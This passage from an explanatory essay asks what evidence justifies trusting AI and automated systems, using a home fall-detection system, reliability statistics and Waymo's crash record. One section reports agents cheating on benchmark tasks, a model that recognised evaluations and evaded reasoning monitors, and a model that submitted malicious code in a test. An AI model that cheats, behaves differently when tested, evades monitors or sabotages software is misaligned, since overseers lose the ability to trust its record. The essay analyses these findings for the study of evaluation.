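Voerman and Nickel take a list of other possible reasons from the philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, who had trust between people in mind. The examples on the right apply the list to the home system.

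| Reason to trust someone with a task | A possible example for the home system |
|---|---|
| They have strategic reasons to do it | The operator wins contracts by missing few falls |
| They have prudential reasons to keep your trust | The operator loses her subscription if she cancels |
| Their occupation or role makes them reliable | Trained nurses staff the monitoring desk |
| They value what you value | A charity for older people runs the service |
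| They are too stupid not to do it | A basic smoke alarm can do nothing except sound |
| A reliable third party monitors and checks them | An inspector goes through the logs every year |
| They have been trustworthy in the past | The system has a good record in other homes |
| A reliable third party endorses them | Her doctor recommends the system |
| They believe it is morally right | The staff regard her safety as their duty |

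Most of these are reasons to trust the operator, because they concern motives or roles. The item about stupidity also fits simple machines, since nobody worries that a smoke alarm has a financial motive. The home system can do far more than a smoke alarm, so the woman can't treat its limitations as a reason to trust it.

Manson and O'Neill base trust on outside checks and professional roles. Voerman and Nickel think these aren't enough for telecare, where it may be unclear whether a professional is in charge. They add other strategies, including vouching by people the patient already trusts, incentives for the provider, and a visible commitment to shared values. The last is weak on its own, since a company with conflicting interests can adopt fine principles for appearance's sake.

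They also suggest letting patients help decide what the service is for. Some patients use telecare to feel more in touch with their bodies, or to find out how much they can "get away with" before their health suffers. If everyone involved accepts that purpose, the patient has more reason to think the service will further her own ends. Finally, they want designers to make a user's experience a better guide to how useful the system is, instead of just making it as pleasant as possible. By that standard, a button that runs a fall test would be a better feature for the home system than a cheerful good-night message.

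### What the reasons have to be about

A reason can meet both requirements and still cover only part of what the woman depends on. Manzini and colleagues set out four conditions, because a user trusts both the assistant and its developer, and each can fall short in competence or in alignment.

The assistant must be able to do what it should and avoid what it shouldn't. It must also fit the user's values and interests. Suppose the woman would rather take ten minutes to get up from the bathroom floor alone than have an ambulance crew find her undressed. A home system that called an ambulance the moment she fell would be competent but badly aligned with her. Misalignment can also be accidental. Manzini and colleagues imagine a medical assistant trained on data from an internet forum where non-experts discuss their ailments. Its advice might sound convincing but be unsafe.

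The developer must be competent enough to build a capable assistant, and must have the competence, motives and commitments to build one that serves the user. A careless company could produce a good home system by luck, but a company that doesn't know why the system's radar works may well break it with the next software update.

Research has mostly focused on the assistant's competence. Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and found that they tended to emphasise technical precision at the expense of social and ethical questions. A user who relied on those papers would learn more about how well the system works than about the people behind it.

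Trust is well placed only if the four conditions hold. For her trust to be justified, the woman needs evidence that they do, which Manzini and colleagues look for at three levels.

Developers can test the assistant throughout its development, watch how people use it, and monitor its behaviour after release. These checks can't prove that it deserves trust, partly because complex systems sometimes behave unexpectedly when given new inputs and developers can't foresee every use. Developers may also learn intimate details about users, so users need to know what the company will do with that information.

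A company can publish its principles, set up internal review, have the product tested by a team independent of the people who build it, and explain how it handles reports of failure. Its claims should be precise enough for someone to prove them false, such as "Our radar detects nine in ten falls in a standard bathroom" rather than "We care about your safety."

Companies also have commercial aims that can conflict with all this. Manzini and colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal, and note that a company that signs up to ethical commitments often improves its reputation at once and suffers little if it breaks them. The remaining level is therefore third-party governance, in which regulators, auditors, standards bodies and others check that a company's own monitoring is honest and give users a way to seek redress. Responsibility can also be unclear at this level, because one company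 may build the underlying AI model and another the product.

Manzini and colleagues admit that all this documentation can signal trustworthiness but not fully prove it. They also leave open how much evaluation is enough. Nickel's account suggests that the answer will vary with the user and the power she is granting. The woman may reasonably want more evidence before she lets the system unlock her front door than before she lets it order a box of tablets she can return.

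### Recourse, explanation and verification

Michael Winikoff, a computer scientist at Victoria University of Wellington, proposes a shorter list. He agrees with Nickel that it isn't enough for a system to work well. He thinks that to trust an autonomous system appropriately, people need recourse when it harms them, explanations of its decisions, and verification that it behaves as it should.

Recourse means a way to obtain compensation. In The Conversation's *How to make robots that we can trust*, Winikoff argues that recourse allows people to trust a system even though no system is perfect. He worries that individuals would be at a disadvantage against multinational companies in court, and suggests that insurance modelled on New Zealand's accident scheme might work better. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) describes compensation as one of four kinds of remedy,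 along with correcting the error, punishing those responsible and preventing a repeat.

But recourse is an unusual reason for trust, because it mostly reduces the harm from errors rather than preventing them. The threat of paying compensation may make the company more careful, but it doesn't directly make the radar more likely to detect a fall tonight. Recourse works well for the pharmacy bill, since a prompt refund leaves the woman about where she started, but badly for a missed fall, because she may die from it.

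Explanations matter most when a decision looks wrong but is right. Winikoff's example is software that assigns tasks to disaster rescuers. An order may seem senseless to one rescuer but be best for the whole operation, and he is unlikely to trust it if nobody tells him why. Explanations can also mislead. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with language models, but people were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency.

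An explanation that makes right and wrong answers equally convincing fails Voerman and Nickel's backing requirement. Lumbroso's proposed remedy is to record, with every consequential choice, the condition that would have reversed it. The home system might log that it didn't call an ambulance because the person on the floor got up within 20 seconds, and that it would have called after 60 seconds. An inspector could test this by lying still on the floor for 61 seconds and checking whether the system calls. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, make a similar demand of AI systems that supply people with knowledge.

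A useful explanation would also have to cover the whole system. In *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, Winikoff (2024) complains that research on explanation concentrates on single components, such as one machine-learning algorithm. If no ambulance came, the fault could lie in the radar, the software that interprets its data, the rule for deciding when to call, or the telephone connection.

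Winikoff uses "verification" to mean guaranteeing something about a system's decisions with mathematical techniques, for instance that a car will never accelerate when it has detected another car directly ahead. This guarantee doesn't cover cases where the car fails to detect the other one. Similarly, engineers might prove that the home system always calls an ambulance once it has classified a shape as a motionless person. That proof would be valuable, but it wouldn't help if the system classified a motionless person as a heap of towels.

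In The Conversation, Winikoff calls his prerequisites "educated guesses" because nobody had yet run experiments to show which features people need before they will trust such a system. Those experiments would be useful, but they couldn't settle what counts as a good reason to trust a system. If people trusted a home system more when it explained itself, Bansal's result suggests they might also trust its mistakes more.

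Of Manzini and colleagues' four conditions, Winikoff's list seems to cover the system's competence best. Verification addresses competence directly, and explanations help people check it. Winikoff touches on alignment when he adds that some systems should take human values into account. His example is a person with dementia who wants to go for a walk, where the system has to weigh autonomy against safety and decide whether to tell a relative. He treats the developer mainly as someone to claim against. He doesn't address whether the company is competent, which the woman would presumably want to know before she needs to make a claim.

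### How much she has to know herself

It would be unreasonable to expect an older woman living alone to audit a radar. Marchal and colleagues point out that nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone depends on other people's expertise. They add that an expert's trustworthiness comes partly from surrounding institutions, such as peer review and penalties for dishonesty. Nickel argues similarly that because people can question one device only while relying on many others, they are entitled by default to rely on technology unless they have a specific reason for doubt.

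Other people can therefore hold most of the evidence on her behalf, but the basing requirement limits this. If an inspector has a thick file on the home system but the woman has never heard of the inspector, the file gives her no reason to trust the system. If she knows that the inspector approved the system, the approval can be her reason, but only if the inspector is more likely to approve systems that work than systems that don't. Approval from an inspector who approves everything gives her no reason to trust even an excellent system.

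So she can leave the technical questions to an inspector, but she still needs grounds for trusting the inspector. She has to ask whether it can do the job and whose interests it serves, which is roughly what Manzini and colleagues would have her ask about the developer. These questions are easier for her than the technical ones, because she has spent a lifetime judging doctors, builders and relatives, and she can also ask her daughter.

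The woman should know what the system is supposed to do and where (for example, that it detects falls in the bathroom but not in the garden), who tested it, whether they were independent of the company, and whom to ring if it goes wrong. Her daughter could read the test report and the contract. The inspector would need the logs, the record of failures and access to the software. The doctor could tell the family which failures would matter most for this patient, without supervising the system's decisions.

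She also has to stay somewhat alert. *Caveat Usor*, an essay on trust in AI, argues that people should never trust a system blindly, however well designed it is. They need what it calls epistemic vigilance, a readiness to stop taking the system for granted when signs of malfunction appear. This doesn't require actively searching for those signs, which would be incompatible with trust. The woman can manage this because she will notice an ambulance that nobody needed, a dead light on the radar or the wrong tablets in the box.

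This kind of vigilance won't protect her from missed events, though. Someone has to look for those by staging falls and comparing the logs with what hospitals and families report. The woman can't do this herself, and the operator shouldn't be the only one doing it, because it might prefer not to find any missed events.

If nobody is doing that work, or the operator won't let anyone see the results, she has good reason to withhold trust, even if she hasn't found a fault in the radar. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that people are right to withhold deference from an AI system that hasn't met the conditions for it, for instance because its training data are opaque or its track record is poor. She can keep wearing her pendant and find out from the operator who has checked the radar.

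## What a track record can and cannot show

Suppose the operator tells the woman that the home system has never missed an emergency. A track record compares a system's failures with the amount of use in which they occurred, and the operator has told her only about the failures. A system that has handled two emergencies and one that has handled 2,000 can both have perfect records, but the longer record is much better evidence. Fairly simple arithmetic gives the size of the difference.

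### From a clean record to a failure rate

Suppose for now that the home system has the same probability p of missing each emergency, and that the outcome of one doesn't affect the next. The probability that it handles n emergencies in a row is then (1 − p)^n. A system that misses one emergency in ten would handle two in a row 81% of the time, so two successes are only weak evidence that hers is better than that. A system that misses one in ten would handle 29 in a row less than 5% of the time.

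The usual standard, 95% confidence, rules out every miss rate p that would have given a clean record over n emergencies less than a 5% chance. The largest rate left satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report on self-driving cars by Kalra and Paddock, uses the exact formula. With that formula, showing that the miss rate is at most 1 in 100 takes 299 emergencies without a miss.

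| Emergencies handled without a miss | Highest miss rate not ruled out at 95% confidence | Time needed in one home with two emergencies a year | Time needed in 1,000 such homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 1 year | 9 hours |
| 20 | 14% | 10 years | 4 days |
| 100 | 3% | 50 years | 18 days |
| 299 | 1% | 150 years | 8 weeks |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1,500 years | 18 months |

The woman's own experience therefore can't justify much trust that the system will detect emergencies. After ten years without a miss, she still couldn't rule out that it misses one emergency in eight. A thousand homes could together supply the evidence for the 1-in-100 claim in about eight weeks, if they are like hers, they all run the same software, and someone finds out about the misses.

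The system makes 525,600 decisions a year, but a system that never raised an alarm would also get nearly all of them right, so they don't solve this problem. They are evidence of how often the system raises false alarms, which need to be counted separately.

These figures also assume a perfect record. If the system has missed one emergency, the number of emergencies needed to support the 1-in-100 claim rises from 299 to 473. And 95% confidence means that a system with a higher miss rate would have had at most a 5% chance of producing this record, not that there is a 95% probability that the miss rate is below 1 in 100. Estimating that probability also requires some view of how good the system was likely to be before seeing its record.

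### How far testing can go

Kalra and Paddock applied the formula to road deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take around 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 people would die, and the same fleet would need 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't establish the safety of these cars before they go on sale.

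Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) addresses requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. It considers an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time t₀ without failing. Under one mathematical model of this ignorance, the probability that the program runs for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. A program that has run for a year without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another year without failing. An even chance of a billion more failure-free hours would require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

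That seems too pessimistic for most products, because people usually know something else about them. Littlewood and Strigini reviewed the other kinds of evidence and found that each supports only modest claims. Suppose a developer's last eight products all met their reliability targets. If we know nothing else about its methods, the probability that the next one will too is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%. That is encouraging but leaves far too much doubt for an aircraft. A mathematical proof applies to a description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Two separately written programs can back each other up, but experiments showed that they tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

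Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units after 6,380 units of testing, and 1,054 units after 74,364. Nearly twelve times as much testing made the system less than four times as reliable, probably because testers find the frequent faults early and seldom encounter the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

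Looking back on this work after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) said that the limit on how much reliability anyone can prove depends on the system and on how much evidence is practical to collect. They rejected the common reading that the work set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. They thought cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but then the main doubt becomes whether the simulation is accurate.

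By these standards, 1 missed emergency in 100 is a modest goal, and using the system in a few thousand homes could quickly demonstrate it. It is harder to decide what to do before the system is in that many homes.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian assessor starts with beliefs about how reliable a system is and updates them as the record comes in. This ordinarily requires assigning a probability to every possible miss rate. Few people could justify beliefs that detailed, yet the result depends heavily on them when the record contains few or no failures. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the method finds the lowest confidence consistent with those beliefs and the record.

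*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) presents a version that calculates a minimum confidence in a claim about the failure rate. The assessor enters the failure rate they want to make a claim about, the record, the developer's target failure rate, how confident they were before testing that the product met that target, and the lowest failure rate that current technology allows.

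Suppose the home system's developer aimed for 1 missed emergency in 10,000. After studying laboratory tests and the design, an inspector is 90% confident that the developer succeeded. The woman needs a system that misses no more than 1 in 100. How many emergencies must the system handle before the inspector can be 95% confident that it meets her need?

The inspector hasn't said how the other 10% of the probability is distributed, so the method assumes the worst case, which is a failure rate just above 1 in 100. A system with that rate would fail the woman's requirement but would still usually produce a clean record for a long time, whereas one that missed half of all emergencies would soon be found out. The method also assumes that a system that met the target only just met it. With a 10% chance that the system is bad, the odds that it is good start at 9 to 1. A good system handles an emergency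 with probability 0.9999 and a bad one with probability 0.99, so each emergency handled multiplies the odds by 0.9999/0.99, or about 1.01. Confidence of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, which takes 76 emergencies handled without a failure.

If the inspector had started out only 50% confident, it would take 296 emergencies. At 10%, it would take 517.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for road deaths. An assessor who is already 90% confident that a self-driving car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts at 10% needs 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million lies between the two, although Zhao and colleagues stress that "confidence" means quite different things in the two methods.

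The obvious objection to the method is that the reduction in evidence comes entirely from what the assessor believed beforehand. A developer who is sure of its product could enter 90% as its prior confidence and need only a quarter of the evidence. But the 90% is stated openly, so others can ask what supports it. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking how many similar systems that passed similar checks later proved sound. The method also never supports a failure rate better than the original target, however long the clean record. According to a post in the System Safety mailing list's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* thread, confidence in cars after safe driving also depends heavily on the confidence people had before.

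The remaining doubt matters most when a product is new. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) considers a system that is supposed to fail once in a billion uses. Assessors are 99% sure of this, but if they are wrong, it could fail as often as once in 1,000. The risk on the next use could then be as high as 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³, or about 1 in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong. Changing the claim to one failure in a trillion would barely change the result.

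Suppose the inspector's 10% doubt about the home system includes the possibility that it misses half of all emergencies. The chance that it misses the next one could then be as high as 5%, compared with the developer's target of 0.01%. The woman would be wise to keep her pendant for the first few months, even if she thinks the developer is probably right.

### Rolling out in stages

If nobody can prove a system safe before people use it, a developer can start with a few users and add more as the evidence grows. Many companies do this by instinct. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) use conservative Bayesian inference to work out how fast a developer can safely add users.

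The confidence horizon is the amount of future use for which we can be confident that there will be no accident. Suppose an assessor starts out 90% sure that the system has no dangerous design faults. After any period without an accident, they can be about 95% confident that the system will get through roughly five times as much use again without one. If 100 homes have run the home system for a year without an accident, the horizon is about 500 home-years. That would cover the same 100 homes for five more years, or 1,000 homes for six months.

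A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. If the fleet grows at a steady rate, a horizon of five times its past use lasts only about one and a half times as long as the fleet has already been in use. In one of the paper's examples, a company has produced cars at a constant rate for five years and has a horizon of 7.2 years. When it opens a second factory of the same size, the horizon drops to 5.8 years because more cars use up the same allowance. The company can avoid a sharp drop by expanding in steps.

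The weak point is the 90% confidence that the system has no dangerous faults. That much confidence is reasonable for a simple machine on a closed site, but Bishop and colleagues don't expect it for self-driving cars on public roads. For those cars, they offer only an approximation for early testing, when a company might run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. The home system is probably more like the cars, since it uses learned software in homes with rugs, pets and visitors.

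A real rollout will also have some failures. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the calculation to records that include them. It uses past successes and failures and a few stated beliefs to find the worst-case probability that the system gets through its next uses without failing. An operator could set a minimum for that probability in advance and stop adding homes whenever the probability fell below it.

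### Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has the best-known record of any continuous system. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers and the data behind it.

Crashes involving self-driving cars and human drivers are hard to compare fairly because they are reported differently. Companies like Waymo must report even minor scrapes to the federal road safety agency, which estimates that 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police. Waymo therefore focuses on more serious crashes and counts them regardless of fault. It calculates the human crash rate from police records and mileage in the same counties, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most,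 because busy districts have more crashes. It raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for unreported ones, but doesn't make this adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
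| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The 95% reduction means about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. A count that small could easily have been one or six by chance, but its 95% confidence interval only goes up to about nine, which would still be 85% fewer than human drivers. This is strong evidence that the cars have had far fewer serious crashes than average human drivers in the same places.

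The figures for single cities must be interpreted more carefully. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had no serious crashes, which the site shows as a 100% reduction. But they had driven only 8.6 million miles there, and human drivers would have had about two serious crashes over that distance. Drivers no better than average would have about a 15% chance of having none. In Los Angeles, the cars had no serious crashes in 67 million miles, where human drivers would have had about ten, so the 100% reduction there is strong evidence that the cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

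The average also hides large differences between types of crash. The cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

Waymo's record doesn't yet show much about deaths. The company counts fatal crashes together with serious injuries and gives no separate result for deaths, because it hasn't driven enough miles for one to be statistically significant. Its 271 million miles are very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but they assumed no deaths at all and used a national rate that includes freeways. At that rate, we would expect about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even if there had been none, the record would only show that the cars are no worse than average. Showing that they reduce deaths by 95%, as they do serious crashes, would take at least 5.5 billion miles.

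Waymo adds other evidence, such as a simulated reconstruction of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. An assessor could draw confidence from these results before looking at the road record, to the extent that they believe the simulation.

Quartz reports three objections collected by the Los Angeles Times. Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, there have been few severe crashes to count, and much of the data comes from the company or from studies with its partners. The shortage of severe crashes is a good objection to claims about deaths or about Atlanta, but not to the overall result on serious injuries. The objection about roads is right, but it only limits where the result applies. We can learn little from Waymo's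 record about freeways or snow, and the company doesn't claim otherwise.

Outside checks only partly address the worry about where the data comes from. Federal rules require the crash reports, peer-reviewed journals have published the method, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. But the company that runs the fleet also supplies the mileage, and if any input is wrong, repeating the calculation will reproduce the error. An audit of the inputs would add more than another recalculation.

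The human benchmark in this record includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the cars have beaten the average driver but not necessarily a careful one. Staff can also give the cars information remotely in unusual situations. The record therefore reflects the performance of the cars and staff together, and would be weaker evidence about the same cars with fewer staff.

The home system's operator could copy much of this. It could publish the number of emergencies as well as the number of misses, compare its results with those for similar people who wear pendants, and release the data. It would find it harder than Waymo to count its failures, because a missed fall is much easier to overlook than a car crash.

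### New software and new places

Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software. The company pools the miles because splitting the record would leave too few crashes in each part, and it relies on separate safety checks before each release. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure how the service has affected road safety so far, but it gives weaker evidence about the latest version.

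Littlewood and Strigini saw no limit to the harm a bad fix could do. They argued that people can be as confident in a program after a change as before it only if they are confident that the change introduced no new fault, and that running the new version for a long time is apparently the only way to gain that confidence. After the faulty update to the bathroom radar, for example, the operator would still have years of excellent records, but all of them would be from the earlier software.

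Discarding the old record after every change would waste evidence, though. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends conservative Bayesian inference to new versions and new surroundings by having the assessor state how the old and new failure rates are likely to be related. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) works out how much this helps for a self-driving car that has driven in a city in winter and now has to drive there in summer.

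An assessor is 90% confident that a car will be no less safe in summer than in winter, because the car and its software stay the same and summer has fewer dangerous situations. The assessor is also 80% confident that the car's failure rate in each season is at most 1 in 10,000 situations. After 200 summer situations without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 summer situations. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter situations raises this minimum only to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer situations would. Further winter driving without a failure raises it by less and less.

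Even in a favourable case, with the same software and easier conditions, the old evidence keeps only about an eighth of its value. This figure comes from an illustration and would change with the assessor's beliefs. An operator that moves the home system from modern flats into old farmhouses would be in a worse position, because the farmhouses have thick walls and uneven floors and it has no good reason to think they are easier.

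### Failures that strike many homes at once

The 3/n bound assumes that each emergency is an independent test. If a power cut, a telephone fault or a bad update can disable every home system in a region at once, a record from a thousand homes there is much weaker evidence of reliability than a thousand independent tests would be.

Suppose 10,000 homes have used the system for three years and have had 60,000 emergencies in total. During that time the developer released 12 updates, none of which broke fall detection. For estimating the risk that the next update breaks it everywhere, the sample size is 12, however many emergencies there were. We could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 22% of such updates would do so. The woman may reasonably believe the risk is far lower, but she would have to base that belief on how the developer tests its updates rather than on the record.

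Failures can also cluster within one home. A steamed-up bathroom sensor, for instance, might miss every fall until the room dries. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) explain that failures can cluster because difficult conditions persist, or because one error corrupts a program's internal state and causes the next. They show that assuming that failures are independent can make a reliability claim too optimistic, though not in every case.

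They also find that if an assessor doubts that the tests are independent and starts with too little confidence in the system, a growing run of successes can eventually lower the assessor's confidence. In some cases, a record with a few failures supports more confidence than a perfect one. This is probably because we would also expect a long unbroken run if successes came in streaks, in which case each success is weak evidence about what happens when the streak ends. Scattered failures are at least a sign that the tests are independent.

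### What the record leaves out

An operator can also make a mediocre system look good by choosing what to publish. Suppose the home system misses 5% of emergencies, and the operator runs ten pilot trials with 20 emergencies each. Each trial has a 36% chance of recording no misses, so the chance that at least one of the ten records none is about 99%. The operator could advertise that trial without saying anything false. The remedy is to announce every trial before it starts and publish all the results.

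A track record that omits details can also mislead, even if no one intends it to. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) examined records that count a system's errors without separating false alarms from misses. They found that even an assessor who tries to interpret such a record cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

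Their example of a detailed log has 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two misses. Without the detail, the record would show only four errors in 50,000 decisions, or one in 12,500. But if only 40 of the decisions called for action, the system missed two of those 40, or 5%. An operator could report almost any miss rate as a tiny fraction of a percent by counting every minute when no action was needed as a success.

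Human supervision also distorts a track record. Companies usually test self-driving cars with a trained driver who takes over when something seems about to go wrong, and they publish the number of takeovers per mile. Zhao and colleagues call it wrong, and potentially dangerous, to treat this figure as a measure of safety. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more, pay less attention, and miss moments when they should take over, which would also lower the figure. A company under pressure to lower it also has a reason to discourage takeovers.

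The home system would face the same problem if nurses watched over its pilot scheme and corrected its mistakes. A good result would show that the system and the nurses together miss few emergencies, but not how well the system does alone at night. Fewer corrections could mean that the software had improved or that tired nurses were catching fewer of its mistakes. To tell these apart, someone could record what the system would have done without each nurse's correction and later check whether it would have been right.

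### Agents that can recognise a test

General AI agents, such as those behind OpenAI's dots, have much less of a public record than Waymo's cars, so people rely more on tests. In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes how often agents cheat on their tasks in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
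|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The two Google models differ by a factor of almost eight, so a developer's name is a poor substitute for a record of the particular model. Even at the lowest rate, 0.8%, an agent that carried out 20 tasks a day would cheat about once a week. But the 25 scenarios may not resemble a person's errands, so the rate in ordinary use could be much higher or lower.

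A test may not resemble real use, and an agent may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The same model had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's results, 0.8%. The system card's findings don't show that the model recognised Gray Swan's scenarios or behaved better because of it, but they make that rate harder to interpret.

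In a test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were in a test. They may have been better behaved, better at spotting the test, or both.

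This undermines the 3/n bound more seriously than a small sample does. A small sample gives a wide bound, which more tests will narrow. But if an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind will only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves in tests. The bathroom radar can't recognise a test, so it responds to the daughter lying on the floor as it would to her mother. For an agent with access to the woman's bank account, the better evidence would be a record of what it did with real accounts when nobody was testing it.

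## False alarms, missed events and the cost of acting

Suppose a long, reliable record shows that the home system detects 95% of emergencies and raises a false alarm in only one of every 10,000 decisions. The woman has two emergencies a year, so the system detects 1.9 of them on average. But it makes 525,600 decisions a year, nearly all of them while she is fine, so it also raises about 53 false alarms. Only about 3.5% of its alarms are real. If every alarm brought an ambulance, one would come about once a week, and she would be fine on about 28 visits for every visit when she needed help.

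### Rare emergencies and frequent decisions

The 3.5% is the system's positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that are true alarms:

1.9 / (1.9 + 52.6) ≈ 3.5%

The share of alarms that are real is this low because emergencies have a low base rate, meaning they rarely happen. An emergency begins about once every 262,800 minutes, so a false alarm every 10,000 minutes is about 26 times as frequent.

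| False alarms per decision | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 526 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 53 | 3.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 27% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 78% |

A system that caught every emergency but had the same rate of false alarms would only raise the share of alarms that are true from 3.5% to 3.7%.

If the system checked only once a day with the same error rate, it would raise a false alarm about once in 27 years, and 98% of its alarms would be true. But the woman might lie on the floor for most of a day before it checked. Checking every minute gets help to her sooner but gives the system 1,440 times as many chances to be wrong.

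### Errors that come in runs

So far each false alarm has counted separately, but errors tend to come in runs, because whatever causes a wrong radar reading is usually still there a minute later. If a dressing gown on the bathroom floor typically produces ten wrong readings in a row, and the system makes one call for the whole run, the 53 false readings lead to about five needless calls a year. About 27% of calls are then true. The error rate per decision is unchanged, so a buyer comparing two systems needs to know what each developer counts as one alarm.

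Runs of false readings also make waiting for a second reading a weaker safeguard. If errors were independent, two false readings in a row would occur about once in 190 years. But if each false reading has a 90% chance of being followed by another, which gives runs of ten on average, waiting for a second reading prevents only a tenth of the needless calls. The wristband would probably be a better check than another reading from the same radar, because it detects a pulse, which a dressing gown can't produce.

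Misses also occur in a row, as with the steamed-up bathroom sensor, so checking 60 times in an hour may be little more likely to detect her than checking once.

### When the system should call

A needless ambulance every week sounds intolerable, but whether it is depends on how bad the alternative would be. Let p be the probability that the woman needs help, C_false the cost of calling when she doesn't, and C_miss the cost of failing to call when she does. Calling has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, because it is a mistake only if she is fine. Not calling has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Calling is the better choice when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to:

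p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a missed emergency is 200 times worse than a needless call, the system should call an ambulance whenever the probability of an emergency is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. It should therefore call even when there is a 99% chance that the person is fine.

By that standard, the weekly ambulance is worth it. If a needless call does one unit of harm, two missed emergencies a year would do 400 units without the system. With the system, 53 needless calls do 53 units and the 5% of emergencies it misses do 20, for a total of 73. If a missed emergency were only 20 times worse than a needless call, though, the total would be 40 units a year without the system and 55 with it, and the woman would do better to switch it off. The two options are equally harmful when a missed emergency is about 28 times worse than a needless call.

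The formula requires p to be a probability, but many systems produce a score instead. A score of 25 out of 100 does not necessarily mean a 25% chance that the person needs help, so someone has to check how often people with that score turn out to need it.

It also compares calling with never calling, whereas a continuous system can decide again in a minute. Waiting does little harm if the next reading is likely to show whether someone needs help. If a woman was only kneeling to look under the basin, she will get up, and if she has fallen, the call is delayed by just a minute. This is presumably why the Apple Watch doesn't call straight away. Waiting is a poor choice if the next reading will probably look the same, or if she may be in cardiac arrest.

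Finally, the formula treats every needless call as equally harmful. After a year of weekly false alarms, alarm fatigue may have led the daughter to silence her phone and the ambulance service to stop treating the address as urgent. If only half of the true alarms then brought help, a system that detected 95% of emergencies would bring help in fewer than half of them. False alarms can therefore cause missed events, and a developer who ignores this will set the threshold too low.

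### Who decides how bad a miss is

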